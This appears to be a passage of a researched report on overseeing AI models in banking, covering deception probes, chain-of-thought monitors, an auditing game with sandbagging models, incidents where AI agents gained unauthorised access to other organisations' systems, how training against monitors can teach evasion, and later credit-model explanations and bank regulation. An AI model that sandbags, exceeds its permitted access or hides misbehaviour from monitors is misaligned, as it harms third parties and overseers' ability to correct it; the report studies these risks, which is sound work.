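| Third answer | (0.9, 1) | 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2 | No |

If the third answer is deceptive, the bank could catch it by lowering the threshold to −0.5. But this would also flag any honest answer that scores between −0.5 and 0. A bank may check so many answers that even a small share of false alarms can overwhelm its reviewers.

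Probes need very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For a network the size of nuFormer, a probe on one layer would need 1,024 multiplications per token. The network has 330 million parameters and uses most of them for every token, so the probe would increase the total computation by only a few millionths.

Choosing the threshold is harder. In the made-up example, honest answers to everyday questions might average −2, while honest answers about chemistry average 0.5 because the text is so different. A threshold of 0 would flag most of the honest chemistry answers. To avoid this, the bank needs normal examples from each kind of work the model does.

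In the sandbagging game, the auditors' deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, which made them much more useful than reading transcripts. But the probes also reacted to harmless oddities such as double negatives. The auditors struggled to choose suitable normal examples for comparison and to confirm that the probes were measuring deception at all. A probe might instead respond to deception as a topic and raise an alarm whenever a bank's assistant summarises a scam.

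Probes also produce a score without the reason a reviewer would like to see. To win the sandbagging game, the auditors had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough, and a high probe score was difficult to explain.

### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A monitor can instead read what the model writes. Usually, a second language model reads the chain of thought and the record of actions, and passes anything suspicious to a person. This gives the reviewer a passage to read, but it takes far more computation than a probe. If the second model is as large as the first, checking every token could take about as much computation as producing it.

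Such text has been useful in practice. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, discusses recent incidents in which AI agents did things their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. The agents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and the logs, which made the incidents much easier to notice. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, concludes that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

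In a case at OpenAI that Rein cites, an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A monitor that only alerts staff may therefore be too slow for a bank's agent that can move money. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews activity afterwards from measures that block an action before it happens.

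A chain of thought doesn't contain everything a model computes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The J-lens readout showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence. In the blackmail test, the model had represented the emails as fictional before it wrote its first word.

These computations are short, and models benefit more from writing out longer ones. A text monitor is therefore probably better at catching a long plan than a quick judgement, such as recognising a test or rating an applicant lower because of an address. Taylor and colleagues designed their game for future models that might sandbag without any written reasoning. In late 2025, they thought this assumption was probably too pessimistic for models at the time.

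Even a complete record is useful only if it is truthful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how deceptive it was. An agent that goes too far but records it openly is much easier to catch than one that hides it. Rein recommends that companies treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as other critical security systems.

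Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Both probes and text monitors have this problem, so if a developer trains a model until the monitor stops flagging it, the absence of flags doesn't prove that the behaviour has stopped.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

A review of old records can find what live monitors missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet.

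Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. An AI agent did the search and missed some transcripts that belonged in this group. Anthropic noticed this only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and the missed transcripts contained the fourth case.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed all of these and found the four known cases again, but no others as serious.

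Running a cheap filter before a more careful reader makes a search of this size affordable, and finding the known cases again is a useful check. But the reader examined about 2.3 million transcripts for every serious case and never processed the 98% that the filter had removed, which could easily have included a fault that didn't involve the internet. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it might have shared some of their blind spots.

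Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A bank could guard against this by regularly sending its monitors test cases that should raise an alarm.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

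In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It bases this rating on four claims: models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, the harm from known misalignment should be small, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment that remains.

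Several weaker arguments support the third of these claims. They draw on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. Anthropic rates severe misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone. Together, the arguments can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. One possible weakness is that models recognise tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

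Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason as models improve.

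They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank that relies on a vendor's published safety report would not have access to such examples.

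METR's review was fairly brief and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

Auditors need agreed measurements as well as better access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

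METR's access has since improved. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The review had begun under the earlier terms. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the report, on the risk from models that automate AI research. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

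## Credit-scoring tests of accuracy and explanations

A lender whose staff can read its model needs probes and auditing games much less. Using a readable model is realistic in credit scoring because most credit models work on *tabular data*, with one row per applicant and one named column per fact. But if the readable model is less accurate, the lender will have more defaults or refuse more good customers.

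### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that a readable model can usually come close to the accuracy of an opaque one when the columns in a dataset are meaningful. She concluded that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well.

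Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* quotes an earlier version of Rudin's objection to choosing among explanations: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" The article also describes a hospital project that compared models for predicting complications in pneumonia patients. The neural networks were the most accurate, but a set of readable rules showed that patients with asthma looked safe in the data. They looked safe because the hospital had always sent them to intensive care, where they did well. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but it would have been much harder to find in them.

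FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, ran a contest in 2018 that asked entrants to build an opaque model of repayment on home-equity credit lines and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque models the team had tried. The contest used one data set of about 10,000 borrowers, so the result can't show how often readable models match opaque ones.

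### How large the accuracy gap is

Researchers usually measure a credit model's accuracy by its *AUC*. If we pick at random one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model rated the defaulter as riskier. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A "point" of AUC is 0.01.

The main opaque alternatives to the scorecard are *boosted trees*, such as XGBoost. A decision tree splits applicants by a series of cut-offs, and in a boosted model each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One tree can split on several inputs, so the effect of income may depend on card use and the age of the oldest account, and nobody can read that effect off a model made of hundreds of trees.

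*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues as its baseline. That benchmark compared 41 methods and found that methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points. Neural networks usually do worse than trees on this kind of data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), XGBoost and another tree method beat every neural network tested. One explanation is that trees use cut-offs, which suit inputs such as debt ratios.

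Such gaps do not necessarily result from making a model readable. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, used the records of a large US credit bureau to predict credit-card defaults.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
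| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |

XGBoost was five points ahead of the logistic regression, but it had 15 times as many inputs. With the same 44 inputs as the regression, the opaque network did worse.

Technology companies supplied six more models for the study. One used only 20 inputs and a method designed for transparency. Blattner and colleagues don't reveal which score belongs to which model, but the lowest score is 0.844. The 20-input model was therefore at least 2.4 points better than the logistic regression and at most 2.7 points worse than XGBoost. The regression was also a weak example of a readable model, because the researchers spent little time preparing its inputs. A scorecard builder would have grouped each input's values into bands, which lets the estimated risk rise steeply in one range and stay flat in another.

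An *additive model* learns such shapes from the data:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Each function $f_i$ depends on one input, so people can read it as a curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from small trees that each use one input. It fits a tree to income, then fits one to card use to correct the remaining errors, and cycles through all the inputs up to thousands of times. Adding up the income trees gives the income curve. Some versions also include terms for a few pairs of inputs.

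*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets from many fields. Of these data sets, 79 involved yes-or-no predictions, as credit scoring does. EBMs did slightly better than the other methods on these, a simple method called naive Bayes did poorly, and the results of the other five, including logistic regression and small decision trees, overlapped. The researchers couldn't predict from a data set's size, balance or other properties which method would do best, so a lender has to test several on its own records. They tested no opaque models, so their results don't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one.

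Readable models can also take more computation to train. Billa and colleagues found that a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. Sparse language models also need extra computation, but in these credit-scoring tests every model had to finish its final training within five minutes, so a lender would hardly notice the difference.

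Several credit studies report only small performance gaps between opaque models and readable ones when developers put effort into the readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used SHAP to find the inputs that mattered most to an opaque model of loans from the online lender Lending Club. Readable models trained on just ten of the roughly 87 inputs then performed about as well as the opaque one. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses boosting to produce a points table that people can add up by hand, and reports minimal losses "in many cases" compared with opaque boosted models. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes a model that lost accuracy only in the second decimal place when researchers constrained it to make it easier to explain, though that could still mean several percentage points.

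Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore holds fairly well for ordinary tabular credit data, but not in every case. The remaining gap in accuracy may be worth a lot to a large lender.

### What a point of accuracy is worth

The test data of Blattner and colleagues had a default rate of 15%. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with the same default rate and approves the 700 that its model rates safest. If the risk scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, about 44 of the 700 borrowers would default with an AUC of 0.820, compared with about 32 with an AUC of 0.871. If each default costs $2,500, the better model would save the lender about $30,000, or $43 per loan.

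An improvement of one point, from 0.861 to 0.871, prevents about 2.5 defaults per 1,000 applicants. That is worth about $6 million a year to a lender with a million applicants, but only about $31,000 to one with 5,000. The smaller lender could easily spend more than that on testing and explaining an opaque model.

These figures depend on the cut-off. AUC averages over all cut-offs, including ones no lender would use, so a model with a higher AUC can make worse decisions at the cut-off a lender does use. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) therefore builds its points table to maximise the benefit of the resulting decisions, and compares it with XGBoost on both that benefit and AUC.

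Small gaps between models can also be due to chance. German Credit, a public data set used in many studies, has only 1,000 applicants. If researchers keep 300 of them for testing and 90 of those defaulted, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about three points. Comparing two models on the same applicants is somewhat more precise, because the same people tend to be hard for both models to rate. Even so, a two-point gap on German Credit is weak evidence that one model is better. Blattner and colleagues had about 230,000 test applicants with known outcomes, which reduces the standard error to about 0.1 points. Their five-point gap is certainly not due to chance, but the 0.1-point gap between the two best company models could be.

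### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

A lender that chooses an opaque model still needs reasons for its refusals. SHAP, the most common way to produce them, uses *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. In credit scoring, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant.

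Suppose the reference applicant has a default risk of 10%. Low income alone would raise it to 16%, high card use alone to 20%, and both together to 40%. The increase from each input depends on which one we change first, so the method averages each input's increase over the possible orders.

| Order | Low income adds | High card use adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 6 points (10% to 16%) | 24 points (16% to 40%) |
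| Card use first | 20 points (20% to 40%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 13 points | 17 points |

The two averages add up to the full rise of 30 percentage points. On its own, one input would add 6 points and the other 10. The remaining 14 points appear only when both inputs are present. The method's rule is to split them equally, though nothing in the model makes an equal split the right one.

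For $n$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the predicted risk when the inputs in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With 652 inputs, there are far too many sets to check, so software approximates the result.

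As with the scorecard, the main reason depends on the choice of reference applicant. If the reference applicant also has low income, the starting risk is 16%, income gets no points and card use gets 24. If the reference applicant already has high card use, income gets 20 points and card use gets none.

The same thing happened in a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The late payment was the main reason for the lower score when the applicant was compared with a broad group of applicants who had just passed. Credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had similar payment problems but used only 27% of their credit on average.

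Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the file in the worked example records card use twice under different names, so either entry reveals the other. The three inputs can now be added in six orders. Income adds 20 points in the four orders where it follows at least one card entry, and 6 points in the two where it comes first. Income therefore averages 15.3 points, and each card entry averages 7.3. Income is now the top reason, though neither the applicant nor the prediction has changed.

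Treating related inputs as one block avoids this. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* groups a borrower's balance, credit limit and share of credit in use, because the share is the balance divided by the limit. Changing one without the others would also produce an impossible record, for which the model's prediction may be meaningless.

### Testing explanations on refused applicants

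Blattner and colleagues tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on 3,000 applicants whom they treated as refused because their predicted default risk was above 10%. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal.

Nobody knew the true reasons for a refusal, so the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four inputs explain the refusal, the model should also refuse these applicants. They also counted how many of the four inputs two tools had in common. The table gives average results. The opaque models are XGBoost and the large neural network.

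| Tool | Similar applicants accepted: opaque models | Similar applicants accepted: logistic regression | Shared reasons out of 4: opaque models | Shared reasons out of 4: logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most | 4% | 9% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 27% | | |

The best tools clearly found relevant inputs, but LIME did little better than random choice on the opaque models. LIME creates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. This method suits a logistic regression better than a boosted tree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how well such formulas fit and found that the typical one accounted for only about 54% of the local variation in the model's output.

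LIME did poorly partly because of how people used it. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk, so they could list an applicant's good payment record as a reason for refusal. SHAP tools that ranked inputs this way also did worse. But even the best LIME tool let through 20% of similar applicants, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP tool that counted only increases in risk.

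The test can't prove that an explanation is faithful. Applicants who share four signs of financial trouble probably share others, so the model may refuse them because of inputs that the tool didn't identify. The researchers also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour. On the opaque models, changing the inputs identified by the best group of SHAP tools brought only 13% of refused applicants below the cut-off, compared with 2% for random inputs. Four reasons may be correct and still explain only a small part of a decision that depends on hundreds of inputs.

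The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the opaque models, the suggestions often failed unless they involved many changes or unrealistically large ones.

Two SHAP tools that explained the same refusal by an opaque model agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four reasons. Blattner and colleagues write that grouping similar inputs removes much of this disagreement, but sorting the inputs into 14 types raised the average only to 2.3. Using just four product categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories, tools would often agree by chance.

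### Known answers and unstable ones

In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a working paper from Spain's central bank, Alonso and Carbó (2022) generated artificial borrowers and decided how strongly each input affected default, so they knew the correct ranking of inputs. They trained XGBoost and a neural network on this data and checked whether explanation methods recovered that ranking. SHAP did better than permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. SHAP's performance still varied considerably with the data and the model.

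The artificial inputs were barely correlated, so they were an easier test for SHAP than most real credit data. Alonso and Carbó also compared the explanations with the process that created the defaults. If a model had learned that process imperfectly, a faithful explanation of the model would count as wrong.

Explanations should also be stable, so that two nearly identical applicants don't get different reasons. The evidence conflicts on which methods are stable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested explanations of a neural network on data that included the FICO contest's home-equity borrowers, and rated both SHAP and LIME as highly unstable. DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, was much more stable. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME as the most stable of six methods on German Credit. Studies measure stability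 in different ways, and stability alone doesn't make a method useful, because a method that gave everyone the same reasons would be perfectly stable. On German Credit, LIME and SHAP agreed on only six of the ten most important inputs.

Stability also depends on the model. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME explanations on German Credit scored 0.79 for stability with a random forest, which averages many independent trees, but only 0.64 with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model.

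Ballegeer and Bogaert (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations*, found that models that weight each mistake by its cost to the lender were more cost-efficient but had less stable SHAP and LIME rankings, especially when defaults were rare. Chen and colleagues, cited in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), also found that explanations of credit models became less stable as the numbers of defaults and repayments became more unequal. This is a problem for careful lenders because their borrowers rarely default.

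Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations therefore holds in a weaker form. Some tools find relevant inputs much more often than chance, but a lender can get different reasons by changing the software, the comparison group or the way it records its data. The lender should make these choices before it sees the results, and test them on its own model.

### What past loan records leave out

Almost a third of the test applicants in the study by Blattner and colleagues had no recorded outcome because lenders had refused them. Benchmarks usually measure accuracy only on applicants a lender accepted, but lenders have to score everyone who applies.

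A model trained only on accepted borrowers can learn something false. Suppose branch managers once approved low-income applicants only if they knew the applicants had savings, but nobody recorded the savings. In the data, low-income borrowers would repay well, just as asthma patients seemed to recover well from pneumonia. A model trained on these records would treat low income as a sign of low risk, and a test on other accepted borrowers would not reveal the mistake. Anyone reading a scorecard could at least see that low income earned points. A lender can measure the problem by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

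Economic conditions also change. The applicants in the same study applied for cards in 2011 and 2012, and the researchers followed them until 2014, while the US economy was recovering. Accuracy in those years is weak evidence about accuracy in a recession. Billa and colleagues tested their readable methods with the share of positive cases changed by up to a factor of two, and the methods still overlapped. But a recession can also change which borrowers are risky. If people with large mortgages become more likely to default, a model may rank applicants badly even if it allows for more defaults overall. Testing on later years detects some of these changes, and a one-point gap between models may not last into those years.

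Applicants also respond to the model. Blattner and colleagues warn that someone told to reduce a card balance might take out a personal loan to do it. In the worked example, this would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 16% while the applicant still owed just as much. Lenders can't use past records to measure how much accuracy the new model will lose this way, because those records come from people who weren't responding to it. Clear reasons help honest applicants improve their finances, but they also make it easier to change the score without changing the risk.

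Tabular benchmarks use columns that people have already chosen, whereas Nubank's nuFormer works from raw transactions. The Bank for International Settlements, quoted in International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026), says that non-traditional data such as bank transactions and rent payments can significantly improve default prediction, especially for people with little credit history. A lender could turn some of this data into readable columns, such as the number of months with an overdraft. To find out what an opaque network adds, the lender would have to give the same transactions to the network and to the people building those columns.

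## What banks report and supervisors require

The tools from the credit tests are already common in finance. In 2024, 64% of UK financial firms that used AI explained their models with SHAP, and boosted models made up 32% of reported AI uses. Both figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers.

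### What firms say they understand

The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks and building societies, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. It asked them to describe their firm's understanding of the AI technologies it used, whether built in-house or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% reported "complete understanding" and 46% "partial understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside vendors, which firms understood less well than their own.

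These percentages cover about 100 firms, so each percentage point represents roughly one firm, and a small lender counts as much as a large bank. More than half of the firms using AI had ten or fewer uses for it, while the median for large UK banks was 39. A firm with two scorecards could truthfully report that it fully understands them, but readers could not infer from its answer how well a bank with dozens of neural networks understands its own.

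A scale from partial to complete also mixes different kinds of understanding. One firm may mean that it knows how often its model is wrong, and another that it can explain why the model refused a particular applicant. Of the firms using AI, 81% had at least one method for explaining models, and over half had three or more. Having several methods doesn't show that a firm understands its model, since they can give different explanations for the same refusal.

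### More vendors and more agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that the firms in the two surveys are not directly comparable.

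Vendors supplied 39% of the AI systems in the new survey. Among the systems that firms rated as most important, the vendor share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 24% is not directly comparable with the 34% reported in 2024, because the earlier question also covered systems that firms had built themselves.

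Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most used them to support decisions, 46% let them act within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for any single one of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

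DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms with weak controls may have been less willing to take part. Firms that did take part were reporting to their own regulators and had a reason to look careful, so their unflattering answers are more convincing than their flattering ones. If a quarter of firms claim to understand their vendors' systems well, the true share is probably no higher. Nobody tested whether the people who answered could predict what those systems would do.

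Supervisors' inspections provide a partial check. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work and from tests that firms run with the regulator. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. These findings are consistent with the survey results, which suggest that firms have policies but lack regular checks.

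### The new US guidance on models

US banks used to work under SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on managing the risk of wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

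The Federal Reserve's attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex" method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". Spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules without such a theory don't count as models. The scorecard that gave our applicant 596 points probably does count, because it comes from a logistic regression, though a bank might argue that six rows of points aren't complex.

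How much oversight a model needs depends on its *materiality*, which combines how much business relies on it with its purpose. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. For more important models, the guidance describes three kinds of validation. Reviewers assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no interval.

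The guidance calls the first kind of validation *conceptual soundness*. For some models, it suggests examining the theory behind them. For others, it says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore compare an opaque credit network with a scorecard on the same applicants instead of examining the network's internals. If the network ranked borrowers better, that would be evidence in its favour, but it wouldn't explain why the two models disagreed about a particular person.

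The same logic applies to vendor products, although the guidance accepts that a bank may never receive their code, data or method. Good practice still includes learning about a product's design and development data and checking its results against real outcomes. A bank that relies mainly on the vendor's assurances, as most UK firms say they do, would not meet this standard.

SR 26-2 also keeps *effective challenge*, which means criticism by experts who can find faults, are independent of the developers and have the standing to get changes made. This requirement is about the reviewers, so it applies equally well to a scorecard and a neural network.

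Ignoring the guidance does not itself break a rule, and the document states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skipped validation and then lost a lot of money could therefore face regulatory action.

### The systems the guidance leaves out

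SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is based on the type of technology, whatever the stakes, so it applies both to a chatbot that tidies up meeting notes and to an agent that decides whether to release a payment.

The guidance doesn't define generative AI, so it isn't obvious which models it covers. A network like Nubank's nuFormer first learns to predict the next transaction, so it could in principle generate imaginary customer histories. But a bank would use it only to estimate the risk of default, so I expect an examiner would treat it as an ordinary credit model. A language model that reads an application and writes a recommendation is less clearly covered, even if it influences the same decision.

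The excluded systems are still subject to supervision. Under the guidance, banks should use their existing risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for them. The footnote on unsafe practices still applies, as do consumer protection laws. However, there is no agreed way to validate such a system. Leung (2026) says in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that the agencies will issue a separate request for information on the risks of AI models.

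### Reasons for a refusal

The US duty to explain a refusal comes instead from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The duty applies whatever kind of model the lender uses. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

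The official commentary on Regulation B says giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a letter may list just "length of residence". But the reasons must be the ones the system used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods of finding the main reasons, and others that give similar results. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The table applies both methods to our applicant, using made-up averages.

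| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments 30–59 days late | −14 | −5 | 9 | +5 | 19 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 0 | +10 | 10 | +12 | 12 |

One method ranks credit use first and the other ranks the late payment first, and both rankings are legitimate. A letter with room for four reasons would probably include both factors. But when a model has hundreds of inputs, the choice of method could determine which reasons the applicant learns about.

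These methods assume that each factor has its own points. A boosted model doesn't provide them, so lenders use tools like SHAP as a substitute. With a network that reads raw transactions, the main reason for a decision may be an unnamed pattern across 160 payments. The lender would have to describe that pattern in words, and the description might not fit the customer who receives the letter.

### Smaller banks and their examiners

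Most US banks are far smaller than the banks SR 26-2 was written for. State agencies supervise 3,472 banks with total assets of $8.38 trillion, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). Their average size is about $2.4 billion, less than a tenth of the $30 billion mark. These banks make up about 79% of US banks but hold only a third of the industry's assets.

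In September 2026, the state supervisors' umbrella group published material for inspecting how these banks use AI. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it includes questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers. Cain noted in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that the federal council that coordinates bank examinations had not issued an equivalent. Cain adds that many institutions already use AI without having chosen to, because vendors have added it to their fraud monitoring or customer service software. Examiners may do best to start by asking such a bank where it uses AI.

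A small bank might therefore face detailed questions about a chatbot from a state examiner, even though the main federal guidance on models doesn't cover the chatbot and, in most cases, doesn't cover the bank either. Examiners may also need help understanding AI. A partnership formed by the US Treasury has produced a glossary of AI terms for bank managers, and Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* says the glossary is also for examiners, since some of them are still learning.

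### European rules on credit scores

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Systems that assess loans to companies fall outside this category. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. A neural network plainly meets this test, but a hand-built scorecard may not. Poretschkin and Naeven graded their own scorecard on a five-level scale based on this question.

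Providers of high-risk systems will have to document how they built them, keep logs, and test accuracy and robustness. They must also make each system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The lender must assign overseers who know the system's abilities and limits, are aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, and can override or stop the system. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

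None of this requires anyone to trace a network's circuits. "Limits" could mean, for example, that the model is unreliable for people with less than a year of transactions, which a bank can learn from testing.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment.

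The Court ruled that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

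Such an explanation is easy to give for the scorecard. Our applicant needed 600 points and got 596, but would have scored 618 without the late payment, or 622 with credit use below 10% of the limits. A lender can also explain an opaque network's decision this way by changing the inputs and running it again, without knowing anything about its activations.

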